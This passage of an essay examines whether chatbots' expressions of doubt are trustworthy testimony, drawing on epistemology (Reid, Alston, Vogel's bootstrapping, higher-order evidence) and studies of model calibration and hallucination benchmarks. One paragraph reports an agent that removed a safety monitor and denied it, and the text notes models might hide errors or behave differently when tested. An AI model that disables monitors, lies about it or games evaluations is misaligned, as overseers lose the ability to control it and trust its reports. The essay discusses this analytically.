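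The best answer to Freiman is that people can learn from testimony even when the speaker doesn't believe it. In another of Lackey's cases, a creationist teacher called Stella tells her pupils that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*. She has read this in textbooks but doesn't believe it. Her pupils still seem to come to know it, because what she tells them is reliable. If that is right, a chatbot's lack of beliefs need not prevent people from learning from it. Philosophers who think speakers can only pass on knowledge they have would reject this conclusion.

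This argument also applies to reports of doubt, although a report of doubt or confidence can be a good guide to whether a claim is true even when it misdescribes the speaker's state of mind. If Stella adds "I'm certain of this", she is wrong about herself, but a pupil who takes her to mean that the claim is safe to believe will not be misled. Someone deciding whether to look up the bridge only needs a good guide to the claim, so "I'm not sure" could be useful testimony about the date even if the chatbot has nothing we would call doubt.

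Billy Wheeler proposes a different test, under which a machine can testify if it can deceive people or withhold information depending on the situation. In 2024, Iizuka doubted that chatbots like ChatGPT could do this. That doubt is harder to maintain now that OpenAI has described an agent that removed a safety monitor and then denied it, although a false denial does not prove an intention to deceive. Weng Hong (2026), in *How is "AI testimony" possible?*, also appeals to deception in arguing that we don't need an intermediate category of "quasi-testimony". But machines that pass Wheeler's test also give us more reason to be careful, because they could hide their errors to please their owners.

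In *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, Bell (2026) argues that inventing new concepts does little to answer practical questions, such as which of two AI systems to believe. Bell prefers to treat AI systems as if they were testifiers, except where they differ from people in ways that matter to the question. Past accuracy, for example, matters in much the same way for a human expert and an AI system.

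For reports of doubt, though, the differences may well matter. Bell compares an expert's assertion to an output marked "high confidence", but also notes that people face practical consequences for their judgments in a way that AI systems don't. A surgeon who is often confidently wrong may lose patients and colleagues. If experience like this helps make experts' confidence informative, we can't assume that a chatbot's confidence is informative too. Training can also penalise overconfidence, but we need to know what it actually penalised.

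### Monitoring a chatbot

Elizabeth Fricker, a local reductionist, argues that hearers should monitor speakers for signs of insincerity and incompetence. When someone expresses doubt, a hearer can ask whether they are as unsure as they sound and how well they can tell when they might be wrong. For a chatbot, the first question is about faithfulness and the second is largely about discrimination.

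The Stanford Encyclopedia entry reports evidence from social psychology that people are poor at spotting false testimony, though some researchers dispute this. *A Virtue Theory of Testimony* (Faulkner 2014) describes Miranda Fricker's view that good hearers simply see whether to believe someone, using a sensitivity they have acquired through experience. Prejudice can distort this sensitivity, as when Herbert Greenleaf in *The Talented Mr. Ripley* dismisses Marge Sherwood's correct suspicions as female intuition. It may also mislead us about chatbots, because we acquired it by listening to people.

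Magnus goes through five ways of judging a source and argues that chatbots defeat most of them:

- **Authority.** We can believe a source because it is an established one. Magnus argues that a chatbot cannot be an authority because it models the way people talk, with no independent connection to what they are talking about.
- **Style.** Someone who writes like a physicist usually knows some physics, but a chatbot can write like a physicist whether or not its claims are true.
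- **Plausibility.** We can reject an absurd answer from a chatbot, but a plausible one might be a guess that it doesn't present as a guess.
- **Known cases.** We can test a source on what we already know. (Magnus calls this "calibration", in a different sense from the one used here.) ChatGPT gave good answers about a well-known argument in the philosophy of science, but often terrible ones about a closely related thesis that few papers mention.
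- **Comparison.** We can consult several sources. Asking several chatbots helps little, in Magnus's view, and someone who has better sources available doesn't need the chatbot.

Magnus wrote about the chatbots of 2023, and some of the examples are out of date. In one, a lawyer's chatbot generated a false claim that it had checked legal databases, which it had no way of consulting. Many current systems can search for sources, but users can't tell from that alone whether a chatbot has read a source correctly.

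Magnus also says that a chatbot's expressions of timidity or confidence are "just parameters in its operation, set independently of the claims made". This is too strong. If it were true, the AUROC would be about 0.5, but Yona and colleagues report 0.70 to 0.85. Still, a user cannot tell an informative hedge from an empty one in the chat window. Testing the hedges on a familiar subject may not help much, since they could be informative there and useless on the next subject.

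Iizuka uses a simple model to show how much the accuracy of a hearer's beliefs can depend on the hearer's judgment. Suppose a chatbot makes 100 claims and 60 are true. A user who recognises 90% of the true claims as true and 90% of the false ones as false will believe 54 true claims and 4 false ones, so 93% of what they believe is true. If they recognise only 60% of each, they will believe 36 true claims and 16 false ones, and the figure falls to 69%. If they do no better than a coin toss, the figure is 60%, the same as if they believed everything.

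Good reports of doubt can do this sorting for the user. Adviser B's unflagged answers are also right 93% of the time, although B's overall accuracy is 80% rather than 60%. The user needs to know that the flags work, but doesn't have to recognise errors in an unfamiliar subject.

### Craig's good informant

Edward Craig's *Knowledge and the State of Nature* (1990) explains why accuracy alone is not enough for a source to be useful. Craig suggests that we have the concept of knowledge because people need to pick out good informants. A good informant is likely enough to be right about the question, and the person asking can recognise this. Someone up a tree is a good informant about whether a tiger is coming, because the people on the ground can see that this person has a better view.

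The people below don't have to take the climber's word for it, but a chatbot's "I'm sure" is just another of its statements. It can mark the chatbot as a good informant about a particular question only if the chatbot tends to be right when it says this and the user has some reason to believe that it does.

Another adviser could match Adviser B's 80% accuracy but flag 25 answers at random. On average, those flags would fall on 20 right answers and 5 wrong ones, so 60 of the 75 unflagged answers would be right, or 80%, compared with 93% for B. A new user could not tell the two advisers apart. By Craig's standard, B becomes a good informant about the 75 questions it leaves unflagged, in the sense that matters to the user, only when someone has compared its flags with the right answers. The user could do this, or someone else could do it and publish the results. Whether B could do it by vouching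 for its own flags is a separate question.

### Which disagreements matter to the user

*Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) points out that reductionists and anti-reductionists disagree about what has to be true of hearers, whereas whether AI can make assertions is a question about speakers. Someone who holds either view about human testimony can accept or deny that chatbots assert anything. Deciding whether a chatbot is a speaker therefore doesn't settle what its users need to know before believing it.

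The choice between "testimony-based", "instrument-based" and "technology-based" mostly affects what we call the belief. Under any of these names, a user who relies on a chatbot's doubt, or on its silence, needs some reason to think that the chatbot expresses more doubt about its wrong answers than about its right ones. The assurance view also raises the question of who should be held responsible for a mistake. This matters a great deal to someone who has lost money, but it doesn't affect how likely the chatbot's answer is to be right.

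The dispute between reductionists and anti-reductionists matters for people who know nothing about chatbots. An anti-reductionist who extends the default right to believe testimony to machines would let these people believe a chatbot until it hedges, and a reductionist would not. Once people learn that chatbots make confident mistakes, that default no longer justifies their belief, and both sides should want evidence about how reliable the chatbot is when it expresses no doubt.

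Iizuka's distinction also affects what evidence users need. A user who takes "90% sure" at face value needs the number to be well calibrated, while one who treats it as a reading needs to know how often answers marked "90% sure" are right in practice, and that this rate will last. Both need the model's confidence to discriminate well, meaning that it tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, so they can decide which answers to check.

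Wheeler's point about deception may matter most. A chatbot, unlike a fuel gauge, might answer differently when it is being tested. Its record in tests would then be a poor guide to ordinary use, whether or not we call what it says testimony.

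## Whether a source can vouch for its own reliability

Adviser B's flags are useful, but someone who has just met B doesn't know that. If they ask B, and it replies that nearly all its mistakes are among the answers it flags, have they learned anything?

The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid would have said that a source cannot vouch for its own reliability. *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?* (Barnett, 2013) quotes his remark that when a man's honesty is in doubt, it would be ridiculous to settle the matter by asking him. Both an honest man and a liar would say they were honest. Reid was criticizing the attempt to prove by reasoning that we can trust reasoning.

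William Alston named this problem epistemic circularity, which means defending a source's reliability with premises that come from that source. In *Epistemic Circularity*, Alston (1986) imagines defending sense perception with a list of its successes. For example, you believed there was a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, and there was one. But you know it was there only because you looked. A camera wouldn't help, since somebody has to look at the photographs. Anyone who seriously doubted perception would doubt every item on the list, even though the argument isn't circular in the ordinary logical sense, because the claim that perception is reliable isn't one of its premises.

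Alston nevertheless thought that such an argument could justify its conclusion. If seeing a tree is enough to justify believing it is there, the premises are justified, and the conclusion follows by ordinary induction. But the argument can't rationally persuade someone who doubts the source. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* explains, Alston later admitted that the same argument works for crystal-ball gazing, because if it is reliable, its own record can be used to show that it is. People deciding whether to believe a chatbot want to tell reliable sources from unreliable ones, and this kind of argument won't help them do that.

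Alston calls perception a "basic" source because any good argument for its reliability has to draw on perception itself. A chatbot isn't basic for its users, who can check its answer about the bridge in a local history.

### A gauge checked against itself

Jonathan Vogel's example of Roxanne shows what happens when someone judges a source's reliability only by what the source itself reports. Roxanne has no idea whether her car's fuel gauge is reliable, although it is. On the first day it reads "full", so she believes the tank is full and notes that the gauge was right. On the second day it reads "¼", and she notes that it was right again. After ten days the gauge has a perfect record, and she concludes that it is reliable.

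Philosophers call this bootstrapping. Vogel used it against reliabilism, the theory that Durán and Formanek apply to computer simulations. Roxanne's eyesight and the gauge are both reliable, so every step of her reasoning seems justified under reliabilism. Stewart Cohen argued that the problem affects any theory on which a source can give us knowledge before we know that it is reliable, because such a theory makes it too easy to know that the source is reliable.

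Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, points out that Roxanne's investigation could never have produced evidence against the gauge. He compares her to a king who wants to know whether a jester is a ladies' man. The king orders the jester to describe his conquests if he has had any, and otherwise to make up convincing ones. The king learns nothing about whether the jester is a ladies' man, even if every story is true. Roxanne could have tested the gauge with a dipstick, because its reading could have differed from the gauge's.

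### What self-checking can add

A model that reviews its own answers is in a better position than Roxanne, because the review can contradict the answer. How much this helps depends on how often the review contradicts wrong answers.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 800 right. When it reviews its answers, it endorses 98% of the right ones and 90% of the wrong ones. An independent checker also endorses 98% of the right answers, but only 30% of the wrong ones.

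| | Right answers | Wrong answers | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All answers | 800 | 200 | 80% |
| Endorsed by the model | 784 | 180 | 81% |
| Not endorsed by the model | 16 | 20 | 44% |
| Endorsed by the checker | 784 | 60 | 93% |
| Not endorsed by the checker | 16 | 140 | 10% |

The model's endorsement justifies only about one percentage point more confidence, because the model endorses nearly everything. If it endorsed everything, its endorsement would add nothing. As a measure of confidence, the model's review has an AUROC of 0.54, compared with 0.84 for the checker's.

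If a model could review its own answer repeatedly, with each review independent of the others and the same rates each time, about 14 endorsements in a row would be worth as much as one from the checker. But a model that has overlooked a mistake once will probably overlook it again, particularly if it learned the mistake in training. A second model that learned the same mistake wouldn't be much of a check either. The checker is useful because it rejects wrong answers, and its independence matters because it makes those rejections more likely.

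Bootstrapping is again a danger if a company lets the model grade its own answers. The model endorses 964 of the 1,000 answers, so the company would report 96% accuracy for a model that is right 80% of the time. We can tell how reliable the endorsements are only because someone in this example has the correct answers.

### When admitting doubt is more credible

The model's rare refusals to endorse an answer are much more informative than its endorsements. A refusal raises the chance that the answer is wrong from 20% to 56%.

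Barnett explains why something similar can be true when sources describe their own reliability. In one example, Carol is visiting an island of knights, who always answer correctly, and fools, who answer at random. She thinks each islander is equally likely to be either. If an islander tells her that his neighbour is a knight, she should be 75% confident that the neighbour is one. If he says that he himself is a knight, she should be only 67% confident that he is. All the knights would say this, and so would half the fools, so two-thirds of the islanders who say it are knights.

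This happens because a fool can be wrong about himself in only one way, by saying that he is a knight, and not because fools are vain. He can be wrong about other people in two ways, by calling a fool a knight or a knight a fool. If an islander says that he is a fool, Carol can be certain of it, because no knight would say so, but if he calls his neighbour a fool, she should be only 75% confident that the neighbour is one.

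The claim to be a knight is even less useful if the island also has knaves, who always answer incorrectly, because a knave would also claim to be a knight. If all three kinds are equally likely at first, hearing the claim raises the chances of "knight" and "knave" from 33% to 40% each, so Carol has no more reason than before to believe what the islander says next. Chatbots may be a little like knaves in fields where they have learned a lot of false information, and there they might vouch for themselves just as readily.

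Admissions of doubt are credible on this island because reliable sources never make them. This reasoning fails for a chatbot that hedges from habit. Suppose it is right 80% of the time and hedges 90% of its right answers and 95% of its wrong ones. A hedge then raises the chance of error only from 20% to 21%, while its rare unhedged answers are right 89% of the time. Its confidence is therefore more informative than its doubt. A user who has heard that modesty is more believable than boasting would pay attention to the hedges instead of the unhedged answers.

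### Whether self-assessment needs assessing too

We want warnings because a source's answers can be wrong, but its warnings can be wrong too. Does a trustworthy source also have to judge how reliable its warnings are, and then how reliable that judgment is?

Alston uses a regress like this against philosophers who say that we can't be justified in believing what we see unless we are also justified in believing that sight is reliable. Whatever extra condition they add, they will need another by the same reasoning. They have to stop somewhere, and Alston asks, "But if at some point, why not at the outset?" Someone who thinks accuracy is enough could ask the same question of anyone who requires second-order reliability.

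The best reply is that wanting second-order reliability doesn't commit us to the principle that every ability needs another to supervise it. In the earlier example, checking B's flagged answers reduced the user's loss from 200 to 75, and it would do so even if B gave no estimate of how reliable its flags were. A third level might be worth having if, say, the flags caught most errors about medicine but few about law, and B could report this. We could decide case by case whether that further benefit was worth the trouble.

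For a single decision, the extra levels often make no difference. If an adviser says "80%" but thinks the true figure is equally likely to be 70% or 90%, the user should still treat the answer as 80% likely to be right. The extra uncertainty matters mainly when the user could find out more before deciding.

Ernest Sosa's distinction between animal and reflective knowledge gives another reason for wanting a second level. For Sosa, a true belief from a reliable source is animal knowledge, while reflective knowledge also requires a coherent view of how reliable one's sources are. If we apply this distinction to chatbots, one that is usually right but cannot identify where it goes wrong has something like animal knowledge at best.

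But Cohen and James Van Cleve object that Sosa makes the higher level too easy to reach. Roxanne can reach it by bootstrapping, since her beliefs about the tank, the readings and the gauge's reliability all support each other. They would fit together just as well if the gauge were broken. A chatbot could likewise give a coherent account of its strengths and weaknesses that bore little relation to where it makes mistakes.

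The second level could instead belong to the person who relies on the source. In *On Behalf of a Bi-Level Account of Trust*, Carter applies Sosa's framework to people who trust, and distinguishes trust that merely turns out well from trust that turns out well because the person is good at trusting. In one example, Inspector Pazzi competently trusts a museum curator who has always been trustworthy. This time the curator decides by tossing a coin, and Pazzi's trust turns out well only because the coin happens to land in his favour.

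A record of how B's past flags turned out can show that their accuracy is more than luck. It also stops the regress for B, because it doesn't depend on B's opinion of itself at any level. The record does depend on the testers' answer key, and so on books and eyesight. It wouldn't satisfy a sceptic about eyesight, but people choosing a chatbot already rely on their eyes to read what it writes.

### What a source should do when it learns that it errs often

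Developers could also give such a record to the source itself. Philosophers call this kind of information higher-order evidence because it concerns how well someone has handled their other evidence, and they disagree about what to do with it.

In *Respecting All The Evidence*, Sliwa and Horowitz describe an anaesthetist called Anton who has to choose between dose A and dose B. He concludes that B is right, and his evidence strongly supports B. Then the hospital chef confesses to putting mushrooms in Anton's frittata that make doctors pick the right dose only 60% of the time. The chef is mistaken about the mushrooms, but Anton can't know this. How confident should he now be in dose B?

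In *On Treating Oneself and Others as Thermometers*, White (2009) asks whether we should treat our own beliefs as we would an instrument's readings. White discusses, without fully endorsing, a rule that our confidence in a conclusion should equal our expected reliability. Expected reliability is the average of the levels of reliability we think possible, weighted by how likely each one is. If it is 60%, calibrationists hold that we should be 60% confident in the conclusion.

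The rule must exclude a familiar kind of circularity. Schoenfield (2015), in *A Dilemma for Calibrationism*, imagines a cocky pilot who has calculated that there is enough fuel to reach Hawaii. Ground control warns that pilots at this altitude get such things right only half the time because they lack oxygen. The pilot replies that there is enough fuel, so this must be one of the times when the calculation was right. This is the same method Roxanne used, so calibrationists say that we must estimate our reliability without using the reasoning in question.

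Sliwa and Horowitz object that White's rule doesn't depend on whether the original reasoning was good. Anton's colleague Anna misreads the same evidence and concludes that dose A is right. If she hears the same story about mushrooms, the rule allows her to be 60% confident in A, just as it allows Anton to be 60% confident in B. Sliwa and Horowitz propose that both doctors should be 60% confident in B, because the evidence supports B. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* points out, Anna can't follow this advice, since she thinks the evidence supports A. Schoenfield rejects both rules, arguing that White's makes it too easy to be rational and that the alternative is poorly motivated.

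Maria Lasonen-Aarnio thinks this kind of evidence shouldn't override our original conclusions at all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence*, she argues that we could also have evidence that we had misapplied the rule that told us when to back down. We would then need another rule for that evidence, and so on, unless some rule is immune to such doubts. But if one rule can be immune, it's unclear why the ordinary rules for weighing evidence can't be too. On her view, Anton should stay confident in dose B while accepting that he may well have misjudged his evidence.

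Many philosophers find that combination absurd. Horowitz adds that it would allow bootstrapping. If Anton went through this every day, he could count all his confident decisions as successes and conclude that the mushrooms had never affected him. A calibrationist would count each decision as only 60% likely to be right, and so would not end up with a perfect record.

A separate objection is that any rule for when to back down could undermine itself, because if we had evidence against the rule, following it would mean doubting it. Adam Elga replies that our most basic rules are exempt from this kind of doubt, while David Christensen thinks a rule can bind us even when we have reason to doubt it.

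Suppose a chatbot is 95% confident that the bridge opened in 1931 rather than 1934, then learns that it gets only 60% of such questions right. Under White's rule, it should be 60% confident in 1931. Under Sliwa and Horowitz's, it should be 60% confident in whichever date its evidence favours, which could be 1934. On Lasonen-Aarnio's view, it can remain 95% confident in 1931 if its evidence really supports that. Staying at 95% might be rational for the chatbot, but a user who can't see how well it handled the evidence is better off hearing 60%.

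White's rule has a drawback for users too if the chatbot applies it crudely. A chatbot that said "60%" about every such question would become another Adviser A. The rule allows the chatbot's expected reliability to differ from one question to the next, but the chatbot would then need a more detailed record.

Sherrilyn Roush's version of calibrationism says that we should correct our confidence by looking at how often we are right when we are that confident. Suppose a chatbot is 95% confident in half of its answers, of which 70% are right, and 75% confident in the other half, of which 50% are right. Under Roush's rule, it should say "70%" and "50%" instead, which corrects the numbers without changing which answers it is more confident in. The rule can also raise confidence. A source that is right 80% of the time when it says "60%" should say "80%".

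Users who have the record can make these corrections themselves, as Iizuka does with the clock that is always ten minutes fast, but an agent working alone has to make them before it acts.

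## How well expressed doubt tracks errors, and what readers take from it

Adjusting a model's confidence scores to match its past accuracy improves the scores, but usually doesn't change how the model ranks its answers by confidence. If it often ranks wrong answers above right ones, this kind of adjustment can't identify the wrong ones.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, published by Kadavath and colleagues in 2022, was an encouraging early result. Yona and colleagues list it among several studies that got well-calibrated confidence out of language models. Discrimination has been less impressive. The usual AUROC range of 0.70 to 0.85 comes from studies that Yona and colleagues collected. One of these averaged 0.79 across 30 combinations of model and task, using a method that measures how much a model's repeated answers differ in meaning. GPT-4 reached at most 0.79 on medical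 questions, and GPT-4o mini scored 0.68 to 0.72 on the facts in biographies. These models are old, and newer ones may do better.

### The cost of withholding doubtful answers

Yona and colleagues simulated 25,000 answers, a quarter of them wrong, to find out what such scores mean in practice. Right answers tended to get higher confidence than wrong ones, but the two groups overlapped enough to give an AUROC of 0.71. The researchers then adjusted the confidence scores until calibration was nearly perfect.

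If a developer makes this model withhold answers below a confidence threshold, and raises the threshold until wrong answers fall from 25% of all questions to 5%, the model also withholds 52% of its right answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, it would still withhold about 28% of them. That share falls below 5% only when the AUROC is at least 0.95, which Yona and colleagues say is far above what any reported method achieves on questions that demand a lot of knowledge.

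Withholding 52% of the right answers reduces errors to 5% of all questions, including those the model no longer answers. Out of every 100 questions, the model then gives 36 right answers and 5 wrong ones, so about 12% of the answers a user sees are still wrong. Lowering that share to 5% would require withholding about 97% of the right answers, although this result depends heavily on how the simulation distributes the highest scores.

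Even a well-calibrated model can have to withhold many right answers to avoid errors, because its scores may not separate right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model is 85% confident in 60 answers and 60% confident in another 40, and is right exactly that often. It gets 51 of the first group and 24 of the second right, for a total of 75 right answers and 25 errors. Withholding the 40 less confident answers removes 16 errors and 24 right answers, leaving 9 errors among the other 60. Those 60 all have the same score, so the model can only get down to 5 errors by withholding about 27 of them at random. That leaves about 28 right answers out of the original 75. To keep more of them, the model would need scores closer to 0% and 100% that were still calibrated.

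An AUROC doesn't show how many right answers a particular user would have to give up, since that depends on how many errors the user can accept. Yona and colleagues therefore want researchers to plot the whole curve of right answers against errors. They count a method as progress only if it gives more right answers at the same error rate, because any model can reduce its errors by refusing more questions.

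### Hedges in words

A model can give answers it is unsure of, provided it hedges in the right places. In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) tested models' faithfulness, meaning how well their wording matches their intrinsic uncertainty. They gave 16 models 1,000 questions from each of ten datasets, covering subjects from trivia to mathematics, and averaged each model's faithfulness, giving equal weight to each level of intrinsic confidence. On this scale, a model that always sounds certain scores about 0.5, because its wording is off by 0.1 when its intrinsic confidence is 0.9, by 0.9 when its confidence is 0.1, and by half on average.

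Without instructions to express uncertainty, the models scored between 0.36 and 0.54 on average. Many didn't hedge even when their answers varied a great deal. Asking them to express uncertainty raised the averages to between 0.50 and 0.62, and the exact wording of the request made little difference. These figures are somewhat inflated because they use whichever prompt worked best on each dataset. Even at 0.62, how sure a model sounds differs from how consistent its answers are by 0.38 on average.

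More elaborate prompts, such as ones with worked examples or step-by-step instructions, added at most 0.08 on average. Liu and colleagues then wrote prompts that tell the model to reflect on its confidence before answering, and these improved faithfulness by up to 61%.

Liu and colleagues tried three methods designed to improve factual calibration, the match between confidence and facts, and none reliably made the wording more faithful. Two of them cut faithfulness from 0.51–0.62 to 0.10–0.29. The third, which rescales the model's probabilities, helped in some cases and hurt in others.

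The faithfulness scores are approximate because another model rates how decisive each sentence sounds. On 300 hedged answers, that model's ratings had a correlation of about 0.67 with people's ratings of the hedges. The rating method from the 2024 paper that introduced the measure reached only 0.21 in the same comparison, so the older results deserve less weight.

A model might use "probably" differently from people but consistently. Users could then learn what the model means by it, as Iizuka did with the fast clock. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) looked for this consistency in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each model on each of 11 datasets, they found all the sentences containing a given hedge and averaged the model's intrinsic confidence in them. If the sentences with "I think" average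 0.8, then "I think" means 0.8 for that model on that dataset.

Within a single task, the models used hedges fairly consistently. The confidence a hedge usually conveyed differed from the model's actual confidence in new sentences by 0.08 to 0.16 on average. On other tasks the difference grew to between 0.12 and 0.29, and for GPT-5 it rose from 0.11 to 0.26. Most models also used the same hedge at higher confidence on tasks where they were more accurate. A reader who had learned how much confidence "I think" conveys in GPT-5's answers to history questions could easily misread it in answers to medical questions.

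For most models, readers can learn more from whether the model hedged than from which hedge it chose. Liu and Cohan ranked each model's hedges, such as "probably" and "possibly", by how sure the model was when it used them, then compared the rankings from different tasks. The average correlation was at least 0.68 for most models, but this counted "no hedge" as one of the hedges. When they left it out, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, although it didn't fall for one small model.

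### Whether trained reports carry over to new tasks

Stating confidence as a number can be as uninformative as stating it in words. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes an older study in which models reported an average confidence of 94%, regardless of how good their explanations were. In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, both models, GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 70B, also initially gave scores clustered around values such as 85%, 90% and 95%.

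Steyvers, Belem and Smyth, who ran that study, then trained both models to do better. For each training question, they sampled several answers and measured how often the most common one came up. Next, they checked how often answers with that level of consistency were right, and trained the model to output that figure. If answers that came up nine times in ten were right only 60% of the time, the model learned to output "60%".

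GPT-4.1 mini's stated confidence became much more reliable on new questions of the kinds it had trained on. On school mathematics, its AUROC rose from 0.53, barely better than chance, to 0.76, and its calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, fell from 0.75 to 0.04. Its accuracy hardly changed, so the better AUROC didn't come from getting more answers right.

The researchers also tested the model on three subjects left out of its training. Some versions had learned to rate single answers, some to pick which of two questions they were more likely to get right, and some to do both. The table gives the AUROC of their ratings of single answers.

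| Subject | Before training | Trained to rate answers | Trained to compare questions | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Medicine | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Law | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.66 |

Learning to rate answers helped in all three subjects, though much less than it had in mathematics. Learning to compare questions didn't help the model rate answers, and learning to rate answers didn't reliably help it compare questions. This is surprising if both skills depend on a single sense of how sure the model is. The researchers conclude that the model learned two separate routines, and that training on both together produced something partly shared. This didn't always hold, since joint training made Llama slightly worse at comparing questions.

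Calibration carried over less evenly. After the model learned to rate answers, its calibration error fell from 0.33 to 0.20 on law questions but rose from 0.10 to 0.18 on questions about misconceptions, even though it had become better at ranking the answers there.

These results are somewhat encouraging for people who ask a chatbot about an untested subject. A model trained on mathematics, trivia and exam questions became slightly better at spotting its errors on legal questions. But its best AUROC on law, 0.66, is lower than the 0.71 in the simulation, where cutting errors to 5% meant losing half the right answers.

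The same study tested faithful uncertainty by training some versions of the model to report how consistently they gave the same answer, without checking whether that answer was correct. These versions ranked their answers about as well as the others, but their calibration error was 0.27 higher. They were overconfident because the model repeated its answers more often than it got them right, and correcting this requires an answer key.

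Training can improve both the hedges and the numbers a model uses to express confidence. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) reports that training made a small Qwen model's hedges better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. On one set of factual questions, its hedges did better than several standard methods, including asking the model to state its confidence as a number.

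### Wrong answers and refusals in late 2026

Many of the newest models have been tested on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from the company Artificial Analysis. In *AA-Omniscience* (2025), Jackson, Keating and colleagues asked a range of models 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Each model's score was the percentage of questions it got right minus the percentage it got wrong, with no penalty for refusing to answer. Claude 4.1 Opus scored highest, at 4.8, and only two other models scored above zero.

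Scores have risen sharply since then. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, released in October 2026, drops questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower on it than on the original. Even so, Gemini 4 Carbon scores 54, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 46.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is how often a model gave a wrong answer, rather than a partial answer or none, on the questions it didn't get right. This is easy to mistake for the share of its answers that are wrong. The approximate figures below for Gemini 4 Carbon come from its score and its hallucination rate of 11%, and those for Fable 5.1 come from its score and its accuracy of 68%.

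| Out of 1,000 questions | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 585 | 680 |
| Wrong | 45 | 220 |
| Partial answer or none | 370 | 100 |
| Wrong answers as a share of right and wrong answers | 7% | 24% |

Fable 5.1 gets more questions right than Gemini, but about a quarter of its answers are wrong. The better model to rely on depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a right answer adds 1 point and a wrong answer subtracts L points, Gemini scores 585 − 45L and Fable scores 680 − 220L. Gemini scores higher when L is above about 0.54, that is, when a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good.

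Gemini may be better at recognising its errors, or it may only demand more confidence before it answers, and the figures don't show which. Finding out would require making it answer the other 370 questions and counting how many it got right. Its caution would be justified if it got most of them wrong, but would be withholding many correct answers if it got most of them right. The test also has no separate category for hedged answers, so some of Fable's 220 errors may have come with a warning that isn't reflected in the score.

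Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, but it isn't among the three highest-scoring models. Its score must therefore be 46 or less, which means it answered at most about half of the questions correctly. It gave a partial answer or none to roughly half or more.

Comparing versions of the same model can also show whether it has become better at recognising its errors or just more likely to answer. On the earlier set of questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that Fable 5.1 got 67.2% right, compared with 65.4% for Fable 5, but its hallucination rate was 72.6%, compared with 63.6%. Per 1,000 questions, that is 18 more right answers and 18 more wrong ones, so the two models' scores are level.

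Anthropic describes a similar tradeoff for Mythos 5.1, which refuses factual questions less often than Mythos 5. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* likewise attributes Opus 5's 50% hallucination rate to its tendency to answer when unsure. By the standard Yona and colleagues propose, answering more questions this way isn't progress in self-assessment, although users who can easily check the answers might still prefer it.

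### What readers take from a hedge

*Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* cites a 2025 paper by Steyvers and colleagues, *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, as evidence that models' explicit statements of confidence are less informative than what researchers can infer from signals such as the consistency of repeated answers. Ordinary users see only the explicit statements, so they get the poorer information.

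*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* notes that people vary widely in how much uncertainty they infer from the same hedge, so a developer can choose a hedge that conveys the right amount of uncertainty to the average reader and still mislead many others.

Hedges placed only on errors can help people make better decisions, rather than just making them warier. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports an experiment in which people could accept or reject an AI partner's contributions to a task. In one condition, the researchers hedged all the wrong contributions and none of the right ones. People still accepted 34% of the wrong contributions, compared with 59% when there were no hedges. They accepted 74% of the right contributions, compared with 79% without hedges, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

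In another, more realistic condition, 69% of the hedges were on wrong contributions and the rest were on right ones. Acceptance fell from 57% to 41% for wrong contributions, though that drop could be due to chance, and from 87% to 49% for right ones. If these figures hold, 100 such hedges would stop people from accepting about 11 of the 69 errors but also about 12 of the 31 right contributions, making people more cautious but no more accurate.

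People seem to have relied on the hedges instead of their own judgment. Without hedges, they accepted 87% of these right contributions and 57% of the wrong ones, so they had some ability to tell them apart. With hedges, the gap shrank from 30 percentage points to 8.

Explaining the doubt, as Dorsch and Deroy proposed for the child-welfare tool, might help people use it more selectively. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a user study with about 200 participants that gives this idea little support so far. Participants saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, an explanation of its verdict, or neither. The three groups were about equally confident in their decisions, at 5.7 or 5.8 on a seven-point scale, and gave similar ratings of how much they had relied on the AI.

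The AI's level of certainty did affect participants' confidence in their decisions, which was about a quarter of a point higher when the AI's certainty was high than when it was low. This effect is small and concerns only how people felt about their decisions. An explanation could still improve the decisions without changing anyone's confidence.

Other research is more favourable to expressing doubt. Liu and colleagues cite earlier studies in which uncertain language made users more careful and made teams of people and AI systems more accurate. Li and Steyvers's participants also became more accurate when they were given near-perfect confidence ratings and constant feedback. The results are compatible if people benefit from doubt that is usually expressed about the answers most likely to be wrong, especially when they have had a chance to learn what it means. Current chatbots seldom express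 doubt that accurately or give users that chance to learn.

Of Adviser B's 25 flags, 15 fall on errors, which makes them slightly less precise than the realistic hedges in the experiment. The earlier calculation in B's favour assumed that users would check every flagged answer and correct any mistake. If they accepted or rejected flagged answers as people did in the experiment, they would avoid about 2 errors and lose about 4 right answers because of the flags. That trade-off is worthwhile only if accepting an error does at least one and a half times as much harm as losing a right answer. Users who check the flagged answers avoid the trade-off, because they can keep the ones that turn out to be right.

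## Whether models know more about their own errors than outsiders do

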